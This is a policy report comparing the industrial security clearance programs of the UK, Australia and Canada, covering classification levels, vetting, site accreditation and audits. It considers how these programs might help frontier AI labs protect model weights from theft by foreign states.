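# Industrial security programs in the UK, Australia and Canada and what they would mean for frontier AI labs

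## How governments clear private firms for classified work

An industrial security program is a government scheme that approves private firms to hold classified information and checks that they keep protecting it. Governments run these schemes because they buy aircraft, software and advice from companies, and some of that work requires access to secrets. The UK approves individual sites through its facility security clearance, formerly called List X. Australia has a membership scheme, the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP), and Canada screens companies and their staff through the Contract Security Program. In recent years, foreign intelligence services have also gained reason to steal the most capable AI models, which companies develop themselves as commercial products. Security specialists have begun to ask how much of the existing programs could be applied to protecting these models.

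### Classified information

A government assigns information a classification level based on how much harm it estimates would follow if the wrong people obtained it. The level determines how people must store and send the information and who may read it. The UK Space Agency's *Clearance and Classification* (2025), a guide for companies and academics, describes classification as the restriction on the information and clearance as a person's authorization to see it. To read a particular piece of information, a person with clearance must also have a "need-to-know", meaning that their official duties require it.

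The UK Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* sets three levels of classification. OFFICIAL covers most information the public sector produces, and losing it would normally do no more than moderate damage. Staff need only a basic pre-employment check to see it. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a marking within this level. SECRET covers information whose loss could threaten someone's life or seriously damage the country's security, finances or foreign relations, and regular access requires a form of vetting called Security Check. TOP SECRET is for the most sensitive material, where a leak could do exceptionally grave damage, and regular access requires the more intrusive Developed Vetting.

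The British policy also ties each classification level to the attackers officials expect. Foreign states may target OFFICIAL information, but the government accepts that its controls at that level do not guarantee protection against their most advanced methods. Controls at SECRET must withstand capable states and sophisticated criminal groups. At TOP SECRET, officials assume that hostile states will prioritise getting the information and commit money, technology and people to it over long periods.

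Australia has four classifications above routine OFFICIAL material. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security Principles Framework* (2025) matches them to rising degrees of damage, from limited (OFFICIAL: Sensitive) to exceptionally grave (TOP SECRET). The department's *Guide to Assessing and Protecting Official Information* (2025) gives staff examples of each. Harm of A$10 million to A$100 million to Defence assets suggests OFFICIAL: Sensitive, and harm of A$100 million to A$10 billion suggests PROTECTED. Disruption of all Defence functions suggests SECRET, and the collapse of the Australian economy suggests TOP SECRET. Until August 2023, OFFICIAL: Sensitive was a marker that limited distribution, not a security classification.

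Canada has two sets of security levels, based on whom or what the information could harm. According to the Government of Canada's *Levels of security*, Protected A, B and C cover information that could injure a person, an organization or a government, while Confidential, Secret and Top Secret cover information that could injure the national interest. A Protected C file is therefore not classified, even though it could cause someone extremely grave harm.

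| Harm if exposed | UK | Australia | Canada: national interest | Canada: other interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | OFFICIAL | OFFICIAL: Sensitive | none | none |
| Damage or injury short of serious | OFFICIAL | PROTECTED | Confidential | Protected A |
| Serious | SECRET | SECRET | Secret | Protected B |
| Exceptionally or extremely grave | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | Top Secret | Protected C |

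The rows follow each government's own wording about harm. They are not official equivalences, which governments settle between themselves in bilateral security agreements.

All three countries reserve these levels for government information. The British policy covers information that people create, process or move in their work for the government, and the Australian definition is almost the same. Canada's levels apply to sensitive government information and assets. The UK Cabinet Office also extends its policy to material that outsiders entrust to the government, which would cover a copy the government holds but not the original on a company's own servers. By default, none of the three countries' levels apply to a firm's private research, however much harm its theft might do.

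### What the programs have in common

A firm first needs a reason for access. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024), a contracting authority must sponsor a British firm, which cannot apply for clearance itself. The sponsor can be a government department, a cleared firm that wants to subcontract, an allied government or a body such as NATO. The work must require the firm to keep SECRET material, or foreign material marked CONFIDENTIAL, on its own premises. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Contract Security Manual* (2020) likewise ties clearance to a contract, subcontract or bid, and officials end the clearance when it is no longer needed.

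Australia is less strict at entry level, where any Australian business may apply to join the program without a contract, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Industry Security Program* (2026). A business must justify a higher level of membership. Membership is compulsory for most firms that need access to information classified PROTECTED or above.

The firm must then make someone senior responsible for security. In the UK this is a board member, while a facility security controller manages security day to day. An Australian firm in the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP) appoints a director or senior executive as chief security officer. It also appoints a security officer, and one person may hold both roles. The Australian Department of Defence's *Requirements of a DISP Member* (2026) requires both officers to maintain the clearance that matches the firm's membership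 level. In Canada, the company security officer must be an employee and a Canadian citizen, must be physically in Canada, and reports to senior officials of the firm who also hold clearances.

Vetting starts with these people, then covers the employees who will handle the material. In Canada, applicants for a clearance to see classified information provide ten years of verifiable history, and screeners assess both their reliability and their loyalty to Canada.

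A cleared firm with cleared staff may still not be allowed to keep classified material at its own premises. In Canada, the basic clearance lets screened employees work with sensitive material at restricted sites. The firm needs a further approval to store the material at its own address. That approval covers one site and one contract, so a building approved for one job may need a new assessment for the next, even at the same security level. The firm then needs another approval for its computers. Australia accredits premises and computer systems according to membership level, and new members usually enter at the lowest cyber security level and apply for a higher one later. The British clearance applies to a specific facility from the start, and the assessment covers its physical, personnel and cyber controls together.

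All three governments also check whether the firm is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under the British definition, FOCI exists whenever a foreign interest has the power to direct the firm's affairs against the UK's security interests, even if it has never used that power.

Governments continue to check firms after clearing them. British security advisers visit a site every two years if it holds material up to SECRET, and every year if it holds TOP SECRET material. Canadian inspectors may arrive at any time, with or without notice. Members of the Australian program file an annual security report, and Defence selects some members for desktop audits or for deeper audits that include inspecting documents.

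A firm that fails to meet security requirements can lose its clearance and its classified work. Canadian officials first send a suspension letter, which gives the firm 30 days to explain how it will fix the problem. If they then revoke the clearance, all the firm's personnel screenings end too. Australian officials can limit, downgrade, suspend or terminate a firm's membership in the country's industrial security program. British suppliers face contractual penalties and, in serious cases, prosecution under the Official Secrets Act or the National Security Act.

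The United States program for clearing contractors has the same parts. Firms need a government reason for access, a responsible senior official, vetted staff, approved premises and systems, and a review of foreign ownership. The government also inspects them and can withdraw their clearance based on what it finds.

### Model weights and why states might steal them

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the limit of current capability. It trains a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

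According to RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organization, thieves would want a model's weights more than anything else a lab owns, because the weights are the product of all the costly data, algorithms and computing power that went into them. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A rival would have to repeat all of that work to reproduce such a model, but a thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

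A lab also loses control of a model once it is stolen. Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, that thieves can remove the safety training a lab adds before release. The lab also can't monitor how they use the model or cut off their access. A state could want a stolen model for military purposes. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which may already have rivaled some of the most sophisticated human attackers in their skill at cyberattacks. Both companies have since released stronger models.

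Thiergart argued that sabotage would remain a threat even if theft mattered less because China, the state that most worries American specialists, had built equally good models of its own. If two countries are about level, and AI is doing much of the research that produces the next generation of AI, damaging the other side's models or training data could determine which country pulls ahead. This is a forecast, and Thiergart offered no example of it happening. A lab facing this threat would have to keep intruders from altering its weights as well as from copying them.

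RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered, and cited press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor, on the day its limited release began. The essay does not report that anyone copied the weights or that a state was involved, so the episode is better evidence of how a lab's outer defenses can fail than of what foreign intelligence services have achieved.

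Model weights take up terabytes, which makes a copy slower to move and easier to detect than a copied document or the outline of a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize. But a lab cannot simply lock the weights in an isolated room, as it could a secret document, because it earns its money by running the model for customers over the internet at all hours.

### RAND's security levels

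The same RAND report is the origin of the scale that specialists use to describe how well a lab protects its weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them national security officials and security staff from frontier labs. They sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources, estimated which methods of attack each category could carry out, and set five security levels (SL) to match:

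- SL1 holds off amateurs at best.
- SL2 should stop professional hackers who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which in practice means mainly the agencies of powerful states.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

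The levels rest on expert judgment, and the experts sometimes disagreed sharply. Even the description of SL5, the highest level, includes the qualifier "plausibly". Still, the opponent at that level is much the same as the one in the British policy for TOP SECRET, a hostile state that has made the target a priority.

Labs are some way short of that. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at broadly SL3, a standard not designed to stop state attackers. About a year earlier, in May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. Both are outsiders' estimates, since labs do not publish a rating. A February 2026 risk report from Anthropic provides some evidence of progress. It describes letting only approved programs run on the company's systems, which is an SL4 measure, and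 limiting how fast data can leave its network.

Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working toward SL5, thinks labs could reach SL4 without coordinated help but that SL5 will require industry and government to work together. The clearance programs are therefore an obvious place to look, because they already bring government inspectors, vetting and threat advice into private companies. Thiergart doubted that the American version would fit, because clearances take too long for the industry, many of the labs' key technical staff are not US citizens, and compartmentalizing information as tightly as secret programs do would slow research too much.

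Under British rules, government departments keep ownership of the classified assets that they give to suppliers or that suppliers generate under contract. Sponsorship, inspection and penalties all depend on this ownership. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that a supplier can use the same controls to protect its own technology, but this is voluntary and nobody checks whether the supplier does it. A frontier lab's most valuable asset is technology it made for itself, so it would fall under this voluntary arrangement. It is unclear whether a system that starts only when a government has secrets to share could protect such an asset.

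## The UK facility security clearance, formerly List X

Each British government department grants facility security clearances (FSCs) to its own suppliers. The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC), a Ministry of Defence office in Bristol, does this for defence contracts. It works from a policy that the ministry last revised in March 2024 (version 1.4). The ministry's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), a running list of security notices to industry, still included the 2023 notice on that policy in its 2 December 2026 update.

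Suppose a small software company has a program that picks out ships in radar recordings, and the ministry wants to use it on recordings classified SECRET.

### When a company needs clearance

Whether the company needs an FSC depends on where it will do the work. If its engineers use the recordings at a military base, they need vetting, but their office does not need clearance. The office needs clearance if the recordings are taken there. The same would apply to allied recordings marked CONFIDENTIAL, a level the UK does not have. The company would need another clearance before keeping the recordings at a second office.

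The company cannot apply for itself, so the ministry's project team would sponsor it as the contracting authority. If the company were joining as a subcontractor, the main contractor could sponsor it, but only if the department that placed the original contract agreed.

The UK Ministry of Defence does not explain why companies may not apply on their own, but the reason follows from the purpose of a clearance, which is to assure a particular buyer that a site can protect particular material. ISAC's advisers weigh the threats to a site against the value of what it will hold, and without a contract they would have no material to assess.

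### First talks and the tender

Before inviting bids, the project team usually talks to possible suppliers, and it may need to disclose some secrets to explain the job. It can show or describe the material to company staff on its own premises once they have passed the right checks, and it sponsors any vetting they need. It must not send SECRET material to an uncleared office. The team should describe the likely security requirements early so that the company can estimate their cost, and it can end the talks without giving a reason.

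The company can then bid without an FSC, and the project team must not favour a rival that already has one. Dstl, the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, follows the same rule and starts sponsoring a site only when an uncleared supplier has won, or is about to win, a contract.

Some tenders are secret. If our company had to study sample recordings at its office to write its bid, it would first need a provisional FSC. For this, ISAC runs background checks on the company and inspects the premises if the project team asks. The team decides how much risk to accept at this stage, though the ministry prefers bidders to keep such material at already approved sites. A provisional clearance lets the team release the tender documents but does not allow the company to start the contract.

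The rule for subcontractors is stricter. A main contractor may not give SECRET material to a subcontractor that has only provisional clearance, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026). Until the project team approves the arrangement, the main contractor should normally arrange checks for just two of the subcontractor's employees.

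### How ISAC assesses the company and its site

Once the project team has chosen a company, ISAC must clear the office before the team can award the contract. The company fills in a Government Industry Security Assurance form, and ISAC asks outside bodies about the company's competence and reliability. The current policy does not name these bodies, but an earlier set of rules, the UK Government's *Industrial Security* (2018), listed MI5, the tax authority and the officials who enforce export controls, along with financial checks where necessary.

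The form for proposing an uncleared subcontractor requires the subcontractor's former trading names, its parent company and anyone who holds more than a fifth of its shares or loan capital. It also requires each director's place of birth, present and past nationalities, and every address in the last five years. The subcontractor must be registered in the UK and meet a rule on how many of its directors are British.

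ISAC then appoints a security adviser, usually the one for the region, who reviews the building, the management and the company's procedures and explains what needs to improve. ISAC doesn't charge for the assessment, but the company pays for the improvements. The company can include that cost in its bid, since the project team must advise bidders on the controls they will need. The timing is still awkward for a small firm, which may have to pay for new locks, alarms or computer systems before it has a signed contract.

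If the checks raise concerns about the company or its directors, ISAC consults other authorities and records why it grants or refuses the clearance. If it refuses, it may be unable to tell the company why, because the reason may be sensitive. The project team then chooses another bidder or reruns the tender. If ISAC approves the site, it writes to the company and informs the local police Special Branch and counter-terrorism advisers.

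The adviser visits again after both sides sign the contract but before any secret work begins. This visit includes a risk assessment for the specific job, which may lead to further requirements such as structural changes to the building, new barriers or detection systems.

### The people a cleared company must appoint

The assessment covers management as well as buildings, and the company must fill four posts:

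- The board level contact, a director, approves the company's security instructions to staff and must be senior enough to force improvements.
- The facility security controller trains staff, writes the security instructions and reports breaches. A large supplier needs someone in this post full time.
- The personnel security controller decides which employees to put forward for vetting and keeps a record of their clearances and why they need them.
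- The cyber security officer reviews the company's compliance with cyber rules and manages incidents on its systems.

One person can be both the facility security controller and the personnel security controller, which helps small companies. The board-level contact and both controllers must be British, or dual nationals with British nationality, and must pass vetting. The UK Ministry of Defence's description of the cyber security officer post includes no nationality rule. Companies that hold encryption equipment or atomic information need an additional specialist for each.

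The company must also hold a linked approval called Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA). The FSC applies to a site, whereas IPSA applies to the organisation and how it manages the security of its people. The ministry accredits some suppliers to sponsor their own employees for vetting, according to a defence minister's written answer from March 2025, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). United Kingdom Security Vetting, a Cabinet Office unit, does the vetting. ISAC can sponsor the security controllers, so a company can get its first controller vetted without already having one.

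### How the duties become legally binding

Clearance shows that the company can protect secrets. Its legal duty to protect the radar recordings comes from the contract and a security aspects letter, which lists the classified parts of the work and the level of each. For anything marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above, the company's security obligations take effect only when the contracting authority has notified it by such a letter, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026). The company must sign an acknowledgement before it starts work.

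A separate contract clause, DEFCON 659A, requires companies doing work at SECRET or above to follow the government's security standard. The letter defines the "secret matter" to which the clause refers. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre*, a guidance page for suppliers, the letter provides the legal basis for prosecuting a British contractor under the Official Secrets Act.

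The letter has to be precise because an otherwise unclassified object can contain secret information. The ministry gives the example of an unclassified radio transmitter that operates on a SECRET frequency. During manufacture, the company needs to protect only the parts that could reveal the frequency. Once assembled, the transmitter becomes SECRET. If nobody could discover the frequency without taking the transmitter apart, people without clearance may be able to look at it, but the company must stop them from opening it.

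For the software company, the letter would probably list the recordings and the results of analysing them. If the company adjusted its program using the recordings, the project team would have to decide whether the new version could reveal anything about them, and if so add it to the list. It would be hard to add the original program on the same grounds, because the company wrote it before the contract. The ministry's standard conditions for OFFICIAL and OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE work also state that they do not restrict a supplier's use of documents it generated outside the contract, subject to other people's intellectual property rights. The letter can therefore cover something a company makes, but it is poorly suited to something the company made for itself and sells to other customers.

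The contracting authority reviews the letter at least once a year and whenever it amends the contract. Each new contract needs a new letter, even if the work is the same. The company may challenge a classification, and the Ministry of Defence promises that doing so will not harm the company's interests. A company that subcontracts some of the classified work becomes the contracting authority for that work and must write its own letter.

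### Working under a clearance

Between ISAC's visits, which take place every year or two, the company must immediately report any change that might affect security, such as a new owner, office or computer system, or a new person in one of the security posts. ISAC repeats its background checks whenever the ownership or the board changes. Security staff must also attend ISAC briefings for the company to keep its clearance. A software company that alters its systems every week would need to judge well which alterations to report.

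A cleared company that uses only part of its building for secret work can still do ordinary business in the rest, including receiving customers and other uncleared visitors. It needs approval from both ISAC and the contracting authority before it lets a journalist, a student or the local Member of Parliament near classified material.

Employees may handle information up to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE at home if the facility security controller approves and the company applies the ministry's safeguards. The ministry rarely allows remote work on SECRET material, and only with the ISAC adviser's prior written consent. Engineers on the radar project should therefore expect to work at the cleared office.

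The company must also limit who knows about its clearance. A site's FSC status is OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to decide where to look. The company may tell government personnel and other cleared suppliers, but it may not mention the clearance in job advertisements, publicity or exhibition material. If it applies for a King's Award for Enterprise, a national business prize, the contracting authority must first approve any part of the application that concerns security.

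This secrecy has commercial drawbacks. *The Next Line of Defence* (2026), a study by Babcock and the University of Exeter based on interviews with 20 small British technology suppliers, found that security concerns sometimes prevent companies from showing investors their record of past work. It suggested that the government could confirm such records in confidential briefings. The rule would also stop a company from using its clearance to reassure the public or its commercial customers about its security.

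The facility security controller must report a security breach at once to the contracting authority and, where appropriate, to the police. Incidents involving classified material also go to the ministry's Warning, Advice and Reporting Point for the defence industry. The controller must investigate, record the findings in a register of breaches and send the authority an analysis of the damage.

The board of directors remains contractually responsible, whatever the controller does or fails to do. If the ministry ends a contract because the company violated its security conditions, the Cabinet Office is also informed.

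When the contract ends normally, the contracting authority makes sure the company returns or destroys the classified material. It then tells ISAC that the company has stopped secret work.

### From List X to facility security clearance

List X was the government's record of contractors that held secret material on their own premises. In the UK Government rules of May 2018, a "List X" site was one that officials had granted a facility security clearance. WiredGov's *List X Facility Security Clearance Guidance* also used both names. The ministry used "facility security clearance" in the first version of its current policy, in January 2023.

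The old name is still in use. The ministry's guidance page offers an application form for an account on the "ListXtranet", and a leaflet from ADS (2025), a trade association for aerospace, defence and security companies, refers to "FSC/List X".

Besides protecting secrets, the list saved departments from repeating expensive checks on the same company and its staff, and it made advice simpler for a contractor working for several of them. Anyone could know that List X existed and what it meant, but the list itself was OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE.

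The timing of clearance has changed since 2018, along with the scheme's name. Under the old rules, a department could award a contract to a company with provisional status, and the full review of the site came afterwards. Now ISAC must finish the review and grant full clearance before the award. This prevents a company from holding a contract for secret work while its building is unapproved, but it also means that a delay in clearing the site can delay the award.

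### Waiting times and small companies

It is hard to establish how long that delay lasts, because the government appears to publish neither waiting times for facility clearances nor a count of cleared sites. The 2018 rules warned that approval might take longer if a company had foreign owners or non-British directors, because officials might have to consult other countries' security authorities. The Ministry of Defence also cautions suppliers that ISAC may be unable to approve urgent requests to transport classified material because of "current resource issues". This suggests that ISAC is short of staff, though it does not measure how quickly the office clears sites.

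Ministers have been unwilling to give figures for vetting people either. In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked how long small businesses wait on average for the clearance they need to bid for and carry out defence contracts. Defence minister Louise Sandher-Jones replied that there was no standard time and that in most cases clearance was not needed to start bidding (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). In a second answer eight days later, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis declined to give the longest recent wait (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). Both ministers said the vetting unit was meeting its targets.

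Industry representatives have been more critical. In March 2025 Kevin Craven, the chief executive of ADS, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the time it takes to get a clearance was "a serious problem" (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He said that ADS had set up its own clearance unit two or three years earlier and that the number of clearances it managed had risen from 200 or 300 a year to more than 7,000. Julian David, then chief executive of the technology trade association techUK, said that new companies have to be part of a project to get clearance but cannot learn about the project without it.

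Craven and David were speaking mainly about clearances for individuals, and their members would benefit from a faster system. Their evidence is still relevant to facilities, because a site cannot be cleared until people with the right vetting fill its security posts. The ministry's rules solve only part of David's problem. A project team can sponsor checks on an unknown company's staff and then show them secret material, but the team has to know about the company first. Firms with contacts in the ministry are likely to get noticed more easily than a newcomer from the commercial technology industry.

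The trade association ADS may sponsor clearances for employees of its member companies, case by case, and it advises members on facility clearance. A small company could therefore have a few vetted engineers before it wins secret work, but it would still need a contract and a sponsor to have its office cleared.

Small companies usually enter defence work through large contractors, known as primes, which can add their own requirements. Some firms interviewed by Babcock and the University of Exeter felt that primes held them to a higher security standard than the government would have done directly. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the complaint is notable because Babcock, which commissioned the study, is itself a prime. The researchers proposed a single online portal, shared by government and the primes, to record suppliers' security certificates so that suppliers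 would not have to submit them repeatedly.

The government has promised to make defence work easier for small companies, but the measures it has described are mostly about procurement and finance. In its *Defence Industrial Strategy 2025* (2025), the Ministry of Defence committed to reforming procurement. The UK Government's *Backing UK business*, a campaign page, promises an office to help small defence firms find funding, targets for spending with them and a separate commercial route for their contracts. In March 2026, Defence Online (2026) reported that a forthcoming action plan for small businesses would aim to reduce bureaucracy and lower barriers to entry.

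The ministry's 2026 security notices made much smaller changes. The April notice on subcontracting removed Sweden from a list of countries that require a facility clearance even for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE work. The June notice on security aspects letters updated only some links and the explanation of a cyber security clause.

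## Australia's Defence Industry Security Program

Until April 2019, an Australian company needed a defence contract before it could apply to join the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP), much as a British company still needs a sponsor. The minister for defence industry then opened the program to any Australian business interested in defence work and divided membership into levels. The program's written rules date back to at least 1978, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which examined the program in 2021. The current rules are in the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security Principles Framework (DSPF) Defence Industry Security Program*, last revised in January 2026.

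### Who may join and who must

An applicant must have an Australian business or company number, be solvent, and have people who can pass vetting and fill two security posts. The same rules apply to sole traders, partnerships, trusts, companies and universities. An overseas company cannot join, but it may be able to do classified work if Australia recognises a clearance from the company's own government. Officials also consider whether the applicant has had dealings with terrorist organisations or sanctioned regimes.

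Membership is free, but members pay for whatever they need to meet the standards. The Australian Department of Defence offers small and medium businesses grants of A$10,000 to A$100,000 towards this cost.

A firm must be a member if it:

- needs access to information or assets classified PROTECTED or above;
- supplies, maintains, stores or transports weapons or explosives;
- provides security services at Defence bases or facilities;
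- belongs to the approved group that trades defence goods with the United States without export licences under a treaty;
- has a Defence contract that requires membership.

A trucking company that moves ammunition needs membership in the program even if its drivers never see a classified document. The main exception is for firms whose staff handle classified information only inside Defence facilities, on Defence equipment and networks.

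Any other Australian business that wants defence work may join voluntarily. A business without a contract should apply for Entry level, the lowest, which covers information up to OFFICIAL: Sensitive. Levels 1, 2 and 3 require a justification, and the Australian Department of Defence lists three ways to provide one. A Defence contract manager can confirm that the business already has a contract that needs the higher level, or endorse it for a contract it is about to sign. A company hiring the business as a subcontractor can also endorse it. All three depend on a current or planned contract, so the higher levels work much like British sponsorship.

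The policy does not explain this restriction, but higher levels make more work for the government, which must vet people and accredit buildings and computer networks. Each additional clearance also gives another person potential access to secrets.

New Zealand's defence force is also testing voluntary membership, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Defence Industry Development Strategy* (2026). The pilot lets companies join New Zealand's program without a government contract.

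A frontier lab with an Australian company could join at Entry level if it were looking for defence work. It would get security training, advice and information about threats. But the Entry-level cyber standard covers only the corporate systems that a member uses to correspond with Defence, so the lab could meet it without changing how it protects the servers that hold its model weights.

### Four levels in four domains

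A member has a separate level for each of four domains: governance, personnel security, physical security, and information and cyber security. The table lists the main requirements, and each level adds requirements to those in the row above.

| Level | Highest classification | Governance | Personnel | Physical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | OFFICIAL: Sensitive | Security officers, written policies, risk assessments, and registers of incidents, foreign contacts and travel | Staff screening; officers with Baseline clearance | Written access controls for each site | Essential Eight, a government list of basic defences, at maturity level 2 |
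| 1 | PROTECTED | Register of everyone the firm sponsors for clearance | Security officer with Negative Vetting 1 clearance | One site accredited for PROTECTED | One system accredited for PROTECTED |
| 2 | SECRET | Security officer able to manage security at SECRET | Authority to sponsor Negative Vetting 1 clearances | One site accredited for SECRET | One network accredited for SECRET |
| 3 | TOP SECRET | A senior official's endorsement before the firm sets up a TOP SECRET network | Security officer with Negative Vetting 2 clearance | One site accredited for TOP SECRET | One network accredited for TOP SECRET |

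A firm's governance level must match its highest level in the other three domains. For example, a firm with only Entry-level governance cannot run a SECRET network.

Suppose an engineering consultancy wins a contract to maintain a SECRET communications system at a naval base. Its engineers will use Defence computers, and the consultancy will keep nothing classified at its own office. The engineers need Negative Vetting 1, the clearance for access to SECRET information. The consultancy would apply for:

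- Level 2 in personnel security, so that it can sponsor those clearances;
- Entry level in physical security, because its office will hold no classified material;
- Entry level in cyber security, because its computers will hold none either;
- Level 2 in governance, to match its personnel level.

Because all the classified work takes place on Defence property, membership might not be compulsory unless the contract required it. But without membership the consultancy could not sponsor its own engineers' clearances. It would need to upgrade to Level 2 in physical security to keep SECRET drawings in its office, and also to Level 2 in cyber security to open them on its own computers. Each upgrade requires a justification and another assessment of the firm.

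### The security officers and the clearances they sponsor

The chief security officer needs the power to change company policy and direct resources to security. The security officer does the daily work of writing security plans, training staff, reporting incidents and watching for insider threats. Both must be Australian citizens, and both take a Defence training course when the firm applies and every three years afterwards. The firm must tell the department within 14 days if it replaces either officer.

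Members file their reports through an online portal, where the security officer drafts each one and the chief security officer approves it. A recent upgrade lets firms name an acting chief security officer and lets chief security officers send drafts back for changes (Australian Department of Defence, *Industry Engagement Update June 2026 Edition*, 2026).

The firm's personnel level determines which clearances its security officer can sponsor. The officer can sponsor none at Entry level, Baseline clearances at Level 1, up to Negative Vetting 1 at Level 2, and up to Negative Vetting 2 at Level 3. Officers cannot sponsor a clearance higher than their own. Only certain authorities outside this system can sponsor Positive Vetting, which is more demanding than Negative Vetting 2.

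Once the Australian Government Security Vetting Agency has cleared an employee, the security officer must keep monitoring that person's behaviour and attitude to security. The officer must also report concerns to the agency and withdraw sponsorship when the person no longer needs the clearance.

The firm keeps a register of all positions that need a clearance. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the register should also include some people who never use classified material but could cause Defence considerable harm by abusing their position. A frontier lab has a similar problem with engineers who have never seen a government secret but could copy its weights, although the Australian rule covers only harm to Defence.

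### How the department assesses an applicant

The applicant fills in a form on the portal and must submit it within 30 business days of starting. It also needs an email address that begins "DISP@", on a server in Australia. Officials then:

- check the people the firm has nominated as security officers, and interview them;
- review the firm's security policies, risk documents and cyber defences;
- assess foreign ownership, control or influence;
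- accredit buildings and computer systems if the membership level requires it.

They may also consider whether the firm relies on risky international suppliers or does business with countries whose interests conflict with those of Australia or its allies. They can refuse membership if they think granting it would be against the national interest, even if the firm meets all the other criteria.

If a firm falls short of the security standards, the Australian Department of Defence may put it through a program of improvements. Under the January 2026 policy, the firm must show that it meets the standards for its level before it can become a member. The department's guidance page, *Before applying*, is more lenient on cyber security and allows an applicant to become a member before completing its plan to reach the required standard. This should shorten the wait for membership, but a membership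 certificate no longer proves that the firm's cyber defences meet the standard.

Those cyber rules are also changing. The Australian Department of Defence planned to remove the Essential Eight questionnaire from the portal during an upgrade from 4 to 7 December 2026, and then reassess members under a newer framework.

### Membership as a condition of foreign investment

A firm may also have to join because of a decision by the Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the Australian Treasurer on proposed foreign investments. The January 2026 policy requires Defence contract managers to notify the program's staff when membership is a condition of such a decision.

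This extends the program beyond defence contracts, since a company might have to meet the program's standards because of who is investing in it. The policy does not specify how often the board imposes the condition or which level it requires. Contract managers have to report these cases, so the companies probably already have some connection with Defence.

Australia might use such a condition to place security duties on an AI lab that accepts foreign investment. However, the program's existing standards protect Defence information and the systems a member uses for it. Requiring the lab to join would not by itself protect its model weights, so the government would have to add a requirement that covered them.

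### Annual reports and audits

Each year a member files a security self-assessment report within 10 business days of the anniversary of joining. A board or equivalent body of Australian citizens must agree to the report first. Before signing, the firm should check its records, for example by comparing its list of cleared staff with the names of people who have left.

The firm must report a security incident within 24 hours of discovering it. Without waiting for its annual report, it must also report changes in its ownership, senior staff, finances or international suppliers, joint ventures with foreign companies, and the hiring of foreign nationals. A frontier lab that recruits worldwide would have to file such reports often.

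The department chooses which members to audit based on risk. In a desktop audit, officials review security documents, interview the firm's security staff by telephone and ask about its cyber defences. Deep-dive audits include site visits, physical inspections and interviews with security, HR and IT staff. The firm can comment on a draft of the findings and must carry out the recommendations by an agreed date. The auditors send the results to the Defence official who manages the firm's contract.

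British security advisers visit every cleared site at least once every two years. An Australian member that the department considers low-risk may go longer without a visit, so the department depends more on the firm's own account of its security.

### From informal advice to termination

When a member breaks the rules, officials first try to settle the matter informally. If that fails, they can send formal advice, require the firm to take specific actions and prove it has done so, or impose extra reporting and monitoring. They can then limit, downgrade, suspend or terminate membership, and the firm may also face penalties for breach of contract.

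A downgraded firm loses the entitlements and accreditations that came with its old level. Suspension can disrupt current contracts and stops the firm from taking on new ones that require membership. A firm whose membership is suspended or terminated can no longer sponsor clearances, nor can it receive or keep classified material.

Officials must let the firm respond in writing before they make a final decision against it. The firm can then ask the Australian Department of Defence for a review. The department says a firm that disagrees with the result can go to court or to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. Australian firms therefore have a clearer way to contest a refusal than British firms, which may not learn why officials refused them.

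Almost all of these penalties work by taking away defence business, so they would matter a great deal to a shipbuilder but much less to a frontier lab that earned nearly all its money from commercial customers.

### What the auditors found in 2021

The ANAO examined how well the department enforced these requirements in its contracts and judged its work "partially effective". The auditors read internal records, spoke to staff and industry representatives, and analysed data on applications and contracts. They did not reassess individual decisions to grant membership.

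The auditors had planned to check a statistically valid sample of contracts to see whether each contractor held the right level of membership. They could not do this because the department could not produce a complete list of the contracts that required membership. The department had 16,503 active contracts at the time, worth A$202.4 billion.

The auditors looked at four large contracts from their recent work, all of which required membership. Two of the contractors had been members since signing. Luerssen Australia, which had a contract for patrol vessels, became a member nearly three and a half years after signing. Austal Ships, another shipbuilder, had joined under the old system in 2001 but was still waiting for its new membership. Four contracts are too few to show how common such gaps were.

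The department had expected membership to grow from 600 to about 5,000 after the 2019 reform, but it did not provide the staff to process the applications. By June 2021 it had received 1,267 applications and granted 657. Another 591 were waiting, 237 of them from firms that already held Defence contracts. More than a third of the waiting firms still had to improve their own security, so the department was responsible for only part of the backlog.

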